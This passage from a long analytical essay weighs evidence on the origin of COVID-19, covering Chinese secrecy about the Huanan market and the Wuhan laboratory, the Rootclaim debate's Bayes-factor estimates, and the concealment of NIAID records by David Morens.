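Public health officials took the first swabs at the Huanan market on 30 December, and the authorities closed it for disinfection on 1 January. Between then and the end of March, investigators sampled 457 animals in and around the market, including stray cats, rats and weasels, and the carcasses of rabbits, hedgehogs, badgers and bamboo rats. All tested negative. WHO's advisers found that the testing covered few of the species that can catch the virus, and thought many animals were probably gone before anyone could sample them.

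Chinese investigators had done better after the first SARS epidemic. When new human cases appeared in Guangdong at the end of 2003, the authorities ordered the destruction of traders' civets and raccoon dogs at the Xinyuan market, but they swabbed the culled animals, and 14 of 18 tested positive. They then traced the supply chain and tested animals at breeding farms in 12 provinces. Nobody has published a comparable study of the farms that supplied the Huanan market before the pandemic.

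Emptying the market was a sensible precaution, and officials in a hurry might have failed to arrange tests of the animals. Local officials also had something to hide, because the market's wildlife trade was illegal under Chinese law but had gone on openly. Neither reason requires a laboratory leak, and an official who knew of one would have had good reason to keep the animals for testing, since a single infected raccoon dog could have diverted suspicion from the laboratory. The failure to test them therefore fits a market origin at least as well as a leak.

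The denial that traders had sold live wild animals is more revealing, because local people could see what was on sale. In March 2021, WHO and Chinese experts wrote in a joint report that they had found no verified reports of live mammals being sold at the market around 2019. A few months later, Xiao and colleagues published records of the trade between May 2017 and November 2019, covering 38 species. Traders and local inspectors must have known about it. The officials who briefed the joint team in 2021 may have known too, or lower officials may have deceived them.

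China CDC also had DNA data from the market swabs taken in January 2020, but did not release them until 2023. International researchers then found genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in the data. This was the best physical evidence yet for an animal source, though it does not prove that the animals were infected, since an infected trader could have left the virus in the same stall.

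An official who knew the virus had leaked would have had reason to release the data quickly and encourage suspicion of the animals. Hiding the data makes sense for an official who wants to protect the wildlife trade or deny that the pandemic began in China. The Chinese government's account, that the virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad, conflicts with both main hypotheses. Evidence for either hypothesis would have been unwelcome, whichever was true, so the denial and the delay are not evidence of a leak. If anything, they slightly favour an animal origin.

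Later Chinese surveys are hard to rely on for the same reason. Scientists told SAGO that by November 2021 they had tested 32,479 animal samples from 18 provinces and found no trace of the virus, but they gave few details of how they had chosen the animals. Elsewhere, people had often infected animals, and by October 2023 the World Organisation for Animal Health had counted 775 animal outbreaks in 36 countries. SAGO thought it unlikely that China's only such infections were those in Hong Kong's pet hamsters. If Chinese researchers missed or withheld even infections that animals caught from people, their failure to report an original animal source means little.

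### The institute's database

The Wuhan Institute of Virology kept an online database of the animal samples and virus sequences it had collected. The database went offline on 12 September 2019, and the institute later said it had taken the database down because of hacking attempts. Because of the date, many people suspect that the institute's staff were already hiding an accident.

The timing fits that theory poorly. Genetic analyses cited by WHO's advisers put the first human infection with the main early lineage at about 18 November 2019, with a likely range of 23 October to 8 December. If those dates are right, the database went offline nearly six weeks before the earliest likely infection. The shutdown could still have been a response to a leak if earlier infections left no trace in the genetic data, or if staff discovered a serious safety problem before anyone fell ill. On present evidence,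 a routine or security-related shutdown is about as likely under either hypothesis.

Keeping the database closed after the pandemic began was a separate decision, and it is a better clue. By then the staff knew that outsiders suspected them and that the database might show whether they had held a virus close enough to be the source. If it contained no such virus, sharing it would have helped them. The refusal is still only modest evidence for a laboratory origin, because sceptics could have replied that the institute had removed the incriminating entries, and Chinese authorities might have forbidden the release anyway.

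### Withdrawn sequences and controlled research

In March 2020, a Chinese researcher submitted another group of early sequences, taken from Wuhan patients, to an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and that June asked for their removal (Chang and Langreth, 2021, *Early coronavirus samples were removed from a U.S. database*). The researcher said that the data had been updated and would go to another database, and wanted "to avoid version control issues". The NIH granted the request because researchers who submit data have the right to withdraw it.

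Jesse Bloom, an American virologist, noticed that the sequence data were missing and recovered them in 2021. He said they did not settle where or how the virus had originated. The researcher who withdrew the data would have known what was in the sequences but probably not where the outbreak had started, and nobody has shown whether a superior ordered the withdrawal. Since the recovered data did not clearly favour either hypothesis about the virus's origin, their removal does not either.

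Chinese scientists uploaded a larger collection of 508 sequences from patients in January and February 2020 to a national database, but WHO has requested access without success. The sequences could help show whether the virus entered the human population once or several times. A single introduction could have come from a laboratory accident or an animal, while several would be easier to explain with a group of infected animals. Officials who had not analysed the data would not know which answer it supported, so outsiders can infer little from the decision to withhold it.

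China's controls on publication affected all this research. In March 2020 the central government began requiring official approval for papers on the origin of the virus, as CNN and the Associated Press reported that year. The January order had covered information about the outbreak in general. By March other countries were blaming China for the pandemic, so the government had a motive to control research on the origin even if it did not know the answer, and it would likely have imposed the rule under either hypothesis.

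It also turned Chinese research on the origin into filtered evidence. One study found no antibodies to the virus in 43,850 blood samples that donors in Wuhan had given before the outbreak. The result is useful if the researchers would have been free to report a positive one, but outsiders cannot be sure of that. Reports of infections in Europe before December 2019 have a different weakness, since independent laboratories could not confirm them.

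### The wildlife trade and the closed laboratory

Chinese officials also hid evidence about the market, and have never released records of the farms that supplied it. This weakens a popular argument for a leak, which is that officials would not have hidden so much unless a laboratory was to blame. Local officials had allowed an illegal trade of the kind that had already caused one epidemic, so they had reason to fear an investigation whether or not the virus came from that trade, and national leaders would have been embarrassed either way.

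Supporters of the laboratory-origin hypothesis can reply that some of the information withheld about the market has come out, while the laboratory's records remain secret. Outsiders now have lists of the animals on sale, maps of the early patients and DNA from the stalls. China refused WHO's request for staff health records, safety audits and other documents from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease-control laboratory. Staff at the institute told the international team in 2021 that they had followed proper procedures, but the team did not inspect the laboratories. The Chinese government has proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead.

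The health records matter because the US State Department claimed in 2021 that several researchers at the institute had fallen ill before the outbreak became known, with symptoms that fitted either COVID-19 or an ordinary seasonal illness. Edward Holmes, a virologist who favours an animal origin, has cited a personal communication that one researcher named in theories about these illnesses tested negative for the virus and for antibodies in 2020. Independent investigators could test both claims if they had access to the original records and blood samples.

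According to an ODNI report cited by U.S. Right to Know, China's National Security Commission inspected the institute in early 2020 and tested researchers' blood for exposure to the virus. Chinese officials apparently thought a possible leak was worth investigating, and the government should have the results. Publishing negative results would have been an obvious reply to its accusers, just as the Soviet government could have used its files on Sverdlovsk if they had supported the meat story. This is the strongest argument for treating the closed laboratory as evidence of a leak.

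China's refusal to open its laboratories is not very strong evidence of a leak, because China might also have refused if no leak had occurred. Iraq learned that each disclosure brought further demands, and Beijing could expect the same if it opened one laboratory. Negative tests from a government commission would have persuaded few of Beijing's critics. The laboratories' records might also show careless safety practices that had nothing to do with the pandemic. The refusal probably makes a leak somewhat more likely, but it is much weaker evidence than a refusal by a country that normally allowed foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

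The closed records also limit what anyone can infer from a lack of evidence. The animals most likely to have carried the virus had left the market before anyone tested them, so investigators had little chance of finding an infected one even if the market was the source. The White House overlooks this when it argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed. Nobody independent has seen the laboratory's files, so defenders of the market origin make the same mistake when they say the lack of direct evidence against the laboratory clears it.

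Some of the missing evidence may still exist. WHO's advisers recommend testing archived human and animal samples from before January 2020, tracing the market's animals back to their farms, and interviewing laboratory staff in Wuhan. They think tracing the animals would be worthwhile even five years later.

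## COVID-19: how analysts have put numbers on the cover-up

People who argue about the origin of COVID-19 often call the Chinese cover-up suspicious without saying how suspicious. A debate with $100,000 at stake led several of them to put their reasoning into numbers, and one row of the resulting table is about the cover-up.

### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which tries to settle disputed questions by multiplying Bayes factors. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, held the stakes for a fee of $1,000 and described the contest in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

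The two sides chose and paid the judges, Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. The three sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then took questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf on genetics.

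Miller relied most on evidence from the market, where the first officially confirmed patient was a vendor. Only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan were vendors there, so he thought a leak would have been very unlikely to surface at the market first. Wilf pointed to the coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan and to the virus's furin cleavage site. He argued that a crowded, badly ventilated market could have amplified an infection that began elsewhere.

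Both judges, deciding separately, ruled for Miller and the market origin. Neither relied mainly on arithmetic. Stansifer doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate, and van Treuren also reasoned through the question without one and was relieved to get the same answer. Alexander, who started undecided, ended up about 90% confident of an animal origin, while Wilf did not change his mind.

### The row for the cover-up

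Alexander tabulated the Bayes factors of both debaters, both judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had watched the debate. A factor above 1 favours a leak, and one below 1 favours an animal origin. One row is labelled "Coverup would succeed".

| Analyst | Role | "Coverup would succeed" | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Miller | Argued for the market | 0.1 | About 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for an animal origin |
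| Saar Wilf | Argued for a leak | 0.33 | About 530 to 1 for a leak |
| Eric Stansifer | Judge | 0.1 | About 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Will van Treuren | Judge | 1 | About 285 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Scott Alexander | Blogger | 0.5 | About 17 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Daniel Filan | Viewer | 1 | About 25 to 1 for an animal origin |

Nobody should take Miller's total seriously. Alexander later explained that Miller had been mocking the extreme odds Wilf mentioned during the debate.

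Each entry in the cover-up row is an estimate of how likely it is that, if the virus had leaked, China would have hidden the leak well enough to leave outsiders with only the evidence they have now. Miller put this chance at 0.1, or about one in ten. Alexander had to fit differently organised analyses into one table, so the entries of 1 for van Treuren and Filan may mean only that they did not score this point separately.

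Most people who find the cover-up suspicious are instead asking whether a government that hides things is more likely to be guilty. For the imaginary secretive institution in the first section, hiding things multiplied the odds of guilt by 1.2. Alexander's table has no row for this effect, so the cover-up could only count against a leak. If the true factor is close to 1.2, leaving it out made little difference.

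The entries of 0.1 look too low. By the earlier formula for missing proof, 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), Miller and Stansifer were in effect assuming that the chance of the Chinese government suppressing the proof, *s*, was at most 10%. But the Soviet government kept the Sverdlovsk autopsies from outsiders for 13 years. Miller could reply that far more people have searched for evidence of a leak in Wuhan, and that no incriminating emails or reliable records of sick staff have emerged. A single Soviet case can't establish how often governments suppress such proof, but it makes 10% hard to defend.

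Another row covers the failure to find an infected animal. Alexander and Wilf scored this at 4 to 1 for a leak, and the other four analysts scored it at 1 to 1. By the same formula, a factor of 4 requires at least a 75% chance that proof of an infected animal would have reached outsiders. That also seems too high, since the most suspect animals were gone before anyone tested them.

Replacing every entry in the cover-up row with 1 would not change which origin any analyst found more likely. It would lower Stansifer's odds for an animal origin from 1,300 to 130 and Alexander's from 17 to about 8, and would raise Wilf's odds for a leak to about 1,600.

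### Whether China selected the data

The reader of Alexander's blog who objected that outsiders had seen only what China chose to release raised a more serious problem. This reader thought there had probably been no leak, but worried about the data that did appear, including the early cases on which Miller built his argument. The cover-up row does not address that worry because it concerns proof that never appeared.

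In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander answered that China had hidden evidence about the market too. He added that the authorities had given WHO their files on early patients, and that Western scientists had plotted the patients' addresses and found them centred on the market. To disguise a leak this way, officials would have had to pretend to cover up the market while supplying doctored data that pointed to it. Alexander doubted they were capable of this, since they had let many people leave Wuhan before restricting travel on 23 January. He also reproduced a photograph that Miller had shown in the debate, of the Wuhan institute's coronavirus group dining out without masks on 15 January.

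The photograph is weak evidence. It suggests that the staff did not know of a leak at the time, but a researcher could have carried the virus out without anyone noticing. The argument from incompetence works against an elaborate double bluff, but the data could also have become skewed without one, since officials who sincerely blamed the market would have looked for patients there. Alexander conceded that a more thorough answer would establish when each piece of evidence was collected and how China could have rigged it.

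Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, disputed Alexander's premise. He said the Chinese government had blamed animals at the market from the start, had tried hard to find the source, and had begun to suspect imported frozen food only in late 2020. Alexander replied that by March 2020 China was already pointing to the United States or Italy.

Each is partly right, because China's preferred account changed. In January 2020 officials openly linked the outbreak to the market, so any selection of patients then probably favoured the market. Later they denied the trade in live mammals and withheld the DNA data, which weakened the case for the market. Analysts should therefore adjust for Chinese secrecy separately for each piece of evidence, giving somewhat less weight to the early patient data as evidence for the market and to the failure to find an infected animal as evidence against it.

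### Rootclaim's objection to the verdict

Wilf's main complaint was about the size of the market factor. He had reduced his own factors to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. For example, he thought he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20. He believed the judges had compared this cautious figure with Miller's unadjusted 1 in 10,000 for the market.

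He also pointed out that a Bayes factor compares two probabilities, and that 1 in 10,000, the chance that a leak would first surface at the market, is only one of them. He put the other, the chance that an animal outbreak would first surface there, below 3%. On those figures, the market evidence would favour an animal origin by at most 300 to 1, before any allowance for error. He then argued that the cluster was almost worthless as evidence, because later outbreaks in other cities had also begun at seafood markets. Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of those to imported goods or migrant workers.

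### How Weissman and Levin treat secrecy

Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, also favours a laboratory origin. He wrote in *Covid Origins* (Public i, 2024) that many experts had too much at stake to be open with the public, so he tried to work out the odds himself.

Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* shows how much Alexander's estimate of 17 to 1 for an animal origin depends on evidence about the market. That evidence contributes a combined factor of about 2,200, and without it Alexander's other figures favour a leak by about 130 to 1. Weissman compares the market factor to a billion-to-one DNA match, which is much weaker evidence if the police might have planted the sample. He lists several things that must be true for the factor to be so large, including two that concern possible concealment: that the Chinese authorities had good reasons for dropping some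 early patients with no market link, and that nobody improperly edited the data in other ways. He argues that the factor cannot exceed the odds that everything on his list is true, and suggests about 20 to 1 for the market cluster.

He is right that doubts about the data limit the factor, but his limit is too strict. A fault in the data matters most if it would have produced the pattern around the market. Officials could have created that pattern by deleting patients from other districts, but a random loss of records probably would not have.

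Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, offers evidence that patients are missing from the official data. China's joint report with WHO included 174 patients, but the South China Morning Post, citing unpublished government records, reported 266 cases by the end of 2019, the first on 17 November. Another Chinese paper listed 65 more laboratory-confirmed cases by 29 December than the joint report did. Weissman also notes that the 3 January order to destroy or hand over samples made it harder to identify patients with no market link retrospectively. In this article he treats the secrecy as a reason to distrust the patient data and does not count it as evidence of guilt.

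The joint report's case count is probably incomplete. But the 92 extra cases would weaken the market hypothesis only if they began earlier or elsewhere, and outsiders know little about them apart from the reported November case. They are also easy to confuse with a different group of 92 patients. WHO's investigators searched hospital records from before the first confirmed case, found 92 patients with compatible symptoms, and rejected all of them after a closer review.

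Weissman's best argument that the data are skewed does not require a cover-up. Investigators searched hospitals near the market for patients with a link to it. Of the patients they found, those with no known link typically lived closer to the market than those with one. This is odd if the infection simply spread outwards from the market, but it makes sense if living nearby made a patient more likely to be counted. Alexander suggested instead that vendors might have infected people in neighbouring restaurants, while shoppers came from farther away. He also cited one group of hospitals in which 10 of the 19 earliest patients had market links, even though doctors had admitted some of them before anyone suspected the market. A biased search explains those records less easily than it explains where the patients lived.

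Andrew Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, gives secrecy no number at all. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, starts from even odds and multiplies four factors in favour of a leak:

2.3 × 20 × 27 × 12 ≈ 14,900

The first two factors are for the outbreak beginning in China and, within China, in Wuhan. The third is for when and where patients with no market link fell ill, and the fourth for the pattern of infections among the vendors. The last two depend on patient data from the joint report. If an analyst distrusts those data completely and drops both, the odds fall to 46 to 1.

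Weissman points out that Levin does not adjust for the biased search, and thinks that doing so would strengthen the case for a leak. Levin also leaves out the existence of the market cluster, which would weaken the case. In a comment under *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), Weissman adds that Levin tests only the market version of an animal origin, so the odds of 14,900 to 1 do not apply to an infection on a farm, for example. According to The Money Illusion's *Three Bayesian estimates*, Levin gave odds of 100 million to 1 when he presented a paper with the same title at the Hoover Institution. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 6,000, which is a reason to distrust the precision of either.

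### Changing only the suppression rate

Alexander's figures can show how much the possible selection of data matters. Keep his odds of 130 to 1 for a leak before the market evidence, and his factor of 2,200 for an animal origin from that evidence. Now suppose that, after a leak, there was a chance *s* that officials suppressed enough cases elsewhere in Wuhan to make the rest look exactly like a market outbreak. If they did not, the market pattern was 2,200 times less likely after a leak than after an animal outbreak. The market evidence then favours an animal origin by

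1 ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)/2,200]

| Chance of suppression (*s*) | Market factor for an animal origin | Overall odds | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,200 | 17 to 1 for an animal origin | 6% |
| 0.1% | about 690 | 5 to 1 for an animal origin | 16% |
| 1% | about 96 | 1.4 to 1 for a leak | 58% |
| 5% | about 20 | 6.6 to 1 for a leak | 87% |
| 10% | about 10 | 13 to 1 for a leak | 93% |

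The conclusion reverses when *s*, the chance of such suppression, reaches about 0.7%, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. By comparison, raising Alexander's entry in the cover-up row from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 would increase the probability of a leak only from 6% to 11%. Doubts about the data China released can therefore change the result far more than doubts about the proof it may have hidden.

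The table does not establish that a leak is likely. To leave a perfect imitation of a market outbreak, officials would have had to know which patients to remove while doctors were still finding them, so the higher rates seem implausible for deliberate editing. The starting odds of 130 to 1 need the same scrutiny as the 2,200. They include Alexander's factors of 50 for the new furin cleavage site and 4 for the missing animal. With Miller's factors of 5 and 1, the starting odds fall to about 3.3 to 1, and a suppression rate of 1% gives a 3% probability of a leak instead of 58%.

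### Counting secrecy twice

An analyst can properly account for secrecy when estimating how much more likely China was to withhold information if there had been a leak, and again when estimating how likely the released data were to look as they do, given that China was withholding information. But it is a mistake to count the same effect in both estimates.

The order of 3 January is an example. It has a factor of about 1 as a sign of guilt, but it may have made patients far from the market harder to identify, which is a reason to reduce the market factor. Suppose an analyst makes that reduction and gets the table's odds of 1.4 to 1 for a leak. If the analyst then scores the order at 2 to 1 as a sign of guilt because it hid those patients, the odds double and the probability of a leak rises from 58% to 73%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

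Several signs of secrecy can also have a single cause. By Miller's account, Wilf scored three of them during the debate at 2 to 1 each in favour of a leak: the lack of published contact tracing, the Wuhan institute's alleged attempt to hide the furin cleavage site, and its failure to share its whole database. Multiplying these odds gives 8 to 1, which is correct only if the three signs are independent. If Beijing had told the institute to say as little as possible, that instruction could largely explain all three, and Beijing might have given it whether or not there was a leak.

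Miller made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. He entered 0.001 because a leak would require the institute to have had a suitable virus that it had never disclosed, 0.1 because it had published nothing about the experiments, and another 0.1 for the success of the cover-up. Together these factors make a leak 100,000 times less likely. A laboratory that had kept a virus secret would be unlikely to publish its experiments on it, so the second penalty largely repeats the first. Miller later acknowledged that he might have counted secrecy in too many ways. Alexander, who had argued with Miller about overlapping factors while building the table, warned in Astral Codex Ten that he had probably got some of it wrong himself.

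## COVID-19 in the United States: hidden emails and what they show

On 18 August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), pleaded guilty to conspiring to keep emails about coronavirus research from the public. Unlike most people who hide records, he has explained his actions to a judge, and investigators have read thousands of the emails. His plea does not show how the virus first infected people. Citing it as evidence of a lab leak assumes that he knew something about events in Wuhan.

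### The grant and the Gmail account

Morens worked from 2006 to 2022 in the office of Anthony Fauci, the NIAID director, who led the government's response to COVID-19. In 2014 NIAID, which is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk of new bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, was a close friend of Morens, according to *Wenstrup Releases Takeaways from Interview with Dr. Fauci's Advisor*, by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic.

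In April 2020 NIH terminated the grant because of allegations that the virus had come from the Wuhan institute. Morens and another scientist promised to help Daszak get the grant back and to counter the claim of a leak. They expected requests for their correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, so the three agreed in writing to use Morens's personal Gmail account. The prosecutors' summary of the plea, reprinted in Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges Connected to Concealing Federal*, gives these details without naming the other two men. Roebuck (2026), in *Former Fauci aide admits hiding emails to thwart pandemic inquiry*, identified them from congressional records as Daszak and Gerald Keusch, formerly of Boston University's infectious disease laboratory. Prosecutors had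 charged neither man when Morens pleaded guilty.

Morens wrote openly about the scheme. Unredacted's *Weekend Read House Oversight Emails Suggest National Institute of Health's FOIA Lady* (2024) quotes a February 2021 email in which he said that "our FOIA lady" had taught him to make emails disappear after a request arrived but before the search began. He added that he had deleted most of the earlier emails after sending them to his Gmail account. Straight Arrow News' *House panel accuses NIH, NIAID officials of concealing COVID-19 records* reports a September 2021 email in which he said he preferred Gmail "because my NIH email is FOIA'd constantly" and promised to delete anything he did not want to see in the New York Times.

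Some of the emails were about favours. Daszak sent two bottles of wine to Morens's home, with thanks for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". According to prosecutors, Morens then suggested that he might "deserve" the wine by writing a commentary in a medical journal arguing that the virus had a natural origin. When EcoHealth won a new $7.5 million grant in August 2020, Morens asked, "do I get a kickback???" Daszak replied that he would get "5 more years of FOIA requests", The Washington Times (2026) reports. Morens admitted in his plea that he had accepted illegal gratuities from Daszak, although that exchange could pass for banter. Prosecutors did not charge him with a separate crime for the gratuities.

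### The indictment and the plea

A federal grand jury indicted Morens in April 2026 on five counts, including conspiracy and the destruction and concealment of records, according to CBS News' *Ex-adviser at Fauci's NIAID indicted for allegedly attempting to hide records*. In the Justice Department's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that Morens and the others had acted "to suppress alternative theories regarding the origins of COVID-19".

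In August Morens pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count alone, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Paula Xinis scheduled his sentencing for 12 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026).

According to prosecutors, the hidden emails contained non-public NIH information, plans to influence NIH to fund EcoHealth, edits to EcoHealth's draft letters to NIH's leaders, and "back-channel" information for a senior NIAID official. Morens was secretly helping a friend lobby Morens's own agency for money. He would have had good reason to hide that even if the virus had passed naturally from an animal to people.

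Morens gave the judge a different motive. He said he had diverted emails he considered politically controversial to keep them from being released and misconstrued. Roebuck reports that before the plea, Morens said he had been trying, unwisely, to shield Fauci from people making threats and to keep false claims about the virus from spreading. This resembles the "anticipatory cover-up" over vaccine statistics in the first section. The explanation is probably partly true, since Morens did face hostile requests for his emails. But it is also the most flattering one he could offer before sentencing, and it doesn't mention the wine. In 2024 he told Congress that he had not used Gmail to evade the law, which his plea contradicts.

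Senator Rand Paul, whose referral led to the prosecution, and other Republicans accuse Morens and Fauci of covering up a laboratory leak. Both men deny it (Carlson and Stein, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*, 2026). At a hearing, a critic of the House inquiry conceded that Morens and Daszak had committed misconduct "that must be taken seriously", but said that more than half a million pages of documents had produced no evidence that Fauci caused the pandemic or covered up its origins (Rev, *House Committee on Pandemic Preparedness 11/14/24*, 2024).

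People also disagree about the prosecution. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists declined to discuss Morens but told Carlson and Stein that prosecuting scientists was "a classic authoritarian tactic". Robert Fisher, a lawyer not involved in the case, thought the charges looked solid. Both could be right, since a government can choose whom to prosecute for political reasons and still have good evidence. Prosecutors did not charge Fauci in the Morens case or accuse him of wrongdoing.

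### What Morens could have known about Wuhan

Morens worked in Maryland. Part of his job was to gather information about COVID-19 from grant recipients and other scientists, so if the virus had leaked, he would most likely have heard about it through Daszak. Staff at the Wuhan institute would have had to notice the accident, tell the foreigner who helped fund them, and trust him with a secret that their own government would have punished them for revealing. Daszak would then have had to tell an American official. Suppose the staff would have noticed half the time, told Daszak one time in five, and Daszak would have told Morens half the time. The chance that Morens would have known of a leak, *k*, is then

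0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Suppose there was a 95% chance that Morens would hide his emails if he knew of a leak and a 60% chance if he did not. The second figure is high because he had the grant and the gifts to hide either way. If there was a leak, the chance that he would hide his emails is 0.95*k* + 0.6(1 − *k*). If there was no leak, it is 0.6.

| Chance that Morens would have known of a leak (*k*) | Chance of hiding emails if there was a leak | Bayes factor for a leak |
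|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 |
| 5% | about 62% | about 1.03 |
| 20% | 67% | about 1.12 |
| 100% | 95% | about 1.6 |

All these inputs are guesses, but changing them has little effect on the result. Even if Morens would certainly have known of a leak, his other reasons for secrecy keep the factor below 2. If the chance that he would have known is a more realistic 5%, an observer who began at even odds would move to about 51%.

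The timing also suggests that the three men hid emails because of the grant. They moved to Gmail in April 2020, after NIH had ended Daszak's funding and while the agency was receiving many records requests. If they had known of an accident since the winter, they would have had reason to start sooner.

The contents of the emails count slightly against a leak. Morens and Daszak thought they were writing in private, and if they had known of an accident they might well have mentioned it. The Justice Department, which was trying to show that they had suppressed theories about the origin, cited no such email when it announced the indictment or the plea. If the recovered emails would have revealed that knowledge 60% of the time, the chance of the hiding and the lack of any such email together, if there was a leak, is

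(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.4) + (0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.59

If there was no leak, it is 0.6, so the combined factor is about 0.98. Morens's conduct is therefore almost no evidence either way about the virus's origin.

Blanche's accusation is compatible with this. Morens did promise to counter the claim of a leak, but that doesn't show he knew it was true, since people also fight claims they believe are false. A friend's funding depended on the answer, and his own institute had paid for some of the Wuhan research. Either would have made him want to defeat the theory, even if he had no inside knowledge.

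### The "Proximal Origin" messages

In March 2020 five scientists published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* in Nature Medicine. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research led the group, which included Edward Holmes, the virologist who vouched for the Wuhan researcher's negative tests. They wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The paper became the most widely cited scientific argument against a lab leak.

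In private they had been much less sure. On 31 January Andersen emailed Fauci that some of the virus's features potentially looked engineered. In early February he told his co-authors that an escape from a laboratory was "so friggin' likely", because the Wuhan researchers were already doing that kind of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, worried about the uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested they say they could not tell natural evolution from an escape and were content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. The House inquiry and leaks to journalists made these messages public in 2023.

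Fauci joined a conference call with several of the paper's authors on 1 February. House Republicans accuse him of prompting the paper in order to suppress the leak theory, which he denies. The authors say they changed their minds when new evidence came in, as scientists should. In particular, they learned of a pangolin coronavirus whose spike protein closely matched the new virus's at the site that attaches to human cells, so a feature that had troubled them could evidently arise naturally.

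That is a good answer to the suspicion of engineering, but it only partly addresses the suspicion of an accident, because a laboratory can release a natural virus, just as Compound 19 released an ordinary strain of anthrax. In mid-April, a month after the paper appeared, Andersen was still telling his colleagues that he had not fully ruled out that someone had grown the virus in a laboratory culture. Andersen and his co-authors appear to have had more doubts than they shared with their readers, and Rambaut's message suggests that politics was one reason.

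Even so, none of them was in a position to witness an accident. They were guessing from a published genome, and their private doubts were expert opinions about evidence that everyone else could examine. An analyst who has already counted the furin cleavage site in favour of a leak should not count Andersen's alarm about the genome as separate evidence. The messages justify giving less weight to the paper's confident conclusion, but they don't change the strength of its arguments about the genome.

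### The documents Tulsi Gabbard released

Tulsi Gabbard released her documents in June 2026, at the end of her time as director of national intelligence, under a title asserting that Fauci had funded the research that "sparked" COVID-19. It is well established that NIAID money reached the Wuhan institute through EcoHealth, but whether research there started the pandemic is disputed, and the American grant does not help answer that question.

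One of the documents was a 2020 intelligence assessment that, according to U.S. Right to Know, found conditions at the Wuhan laboratory ripe for an accident. Poor safety makes an accident more likely, but this belongs in the odds an observer starts with, and anyone who already thought the laboratory was unsafe has probably allowed for it.

Gabbard's supporters can fairly ask why the public had to wait six years for the assessment. Officials may have wanted to protect NIAID or avoid a quarrel with China. But intelligence agencies routinely classify what they write about foreign laboratories, so the secrecy would be unsurprising whether or not the virus had leaked from this one. The release was also selective, because an official who had already reached a conclusion chose the documents. Outsiders would learn more from the agencies' full files, including the reasoning of the agencies that favoured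 an animal origin.

### Fauci's refusal to answer

In July 2026 Fauci appeared before the Senate committee that Paul chairs. The Associated Press reported that he repeatedly invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. In August the committee's Republican majority voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress, and Paul asked the Justice Department to prosecute him.

Prosecutors could still have charged Fauci if they thought he had lied to the committee in July 2026, because the pardon President Biden gave him in January 2025 covered only past offences. The pardon makes his silence look worse to his accusers, who can argue that it removed the threat of prosecution and with it any honest reason to refuse to answer. But Paul had been accusing him since 2021 of lying to Congress about whether NIAID had paid for risky virus experiments in Wuhan. Any answer on that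 subject would have been dangerous, whether or not those experiments had anything to do with the pandemic.

On 3 June 2024, Fauci testified in public before the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic and answered its questions. He is unlikely to have learned much about events in Wuhan in 2019 between then and the hearing where he refused to answer. But his legal position had changed, because by July 2026 an administration hostile to him had indicted his former adviser. A cautious lawyer would probably have told him to stay silent whatever he knew, so his refusal is almost no evidence about the virus's origin (a Bayes factor close to 1). It is slightly better evidence that he feared questions about the grants or his past testimony, although the law has its own reasons for not treating such silence as a confession.

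### How hiding the emails increased suspicion

Morens wanted to keep his emails away from people who would use them to accuse his colleagues, but the House subcommittee subpoenaed his Gmail account and obtained about 30,000 more. If he had used his government account, some of the messages would still have been embarrassing, but he would not have had to explain hiding them. He told the subcommittee in May 2024 that he had thought his "snarky and profane comments" would stay within a small group of friends.

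The suspicion soon spread to other people. Brad Wenstrup, the Republican chairman of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, announced an inquiry into a possible conspiracy "at the highest levels" of NIH (*Wenstrup Investigates NIH Conspiracy to Evade FOIA, Avoid Public Transparency*). Tobias (2024) wrote in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, that NIH was already "engulfed in a growing scandal" over its handling of records when the allegation came.

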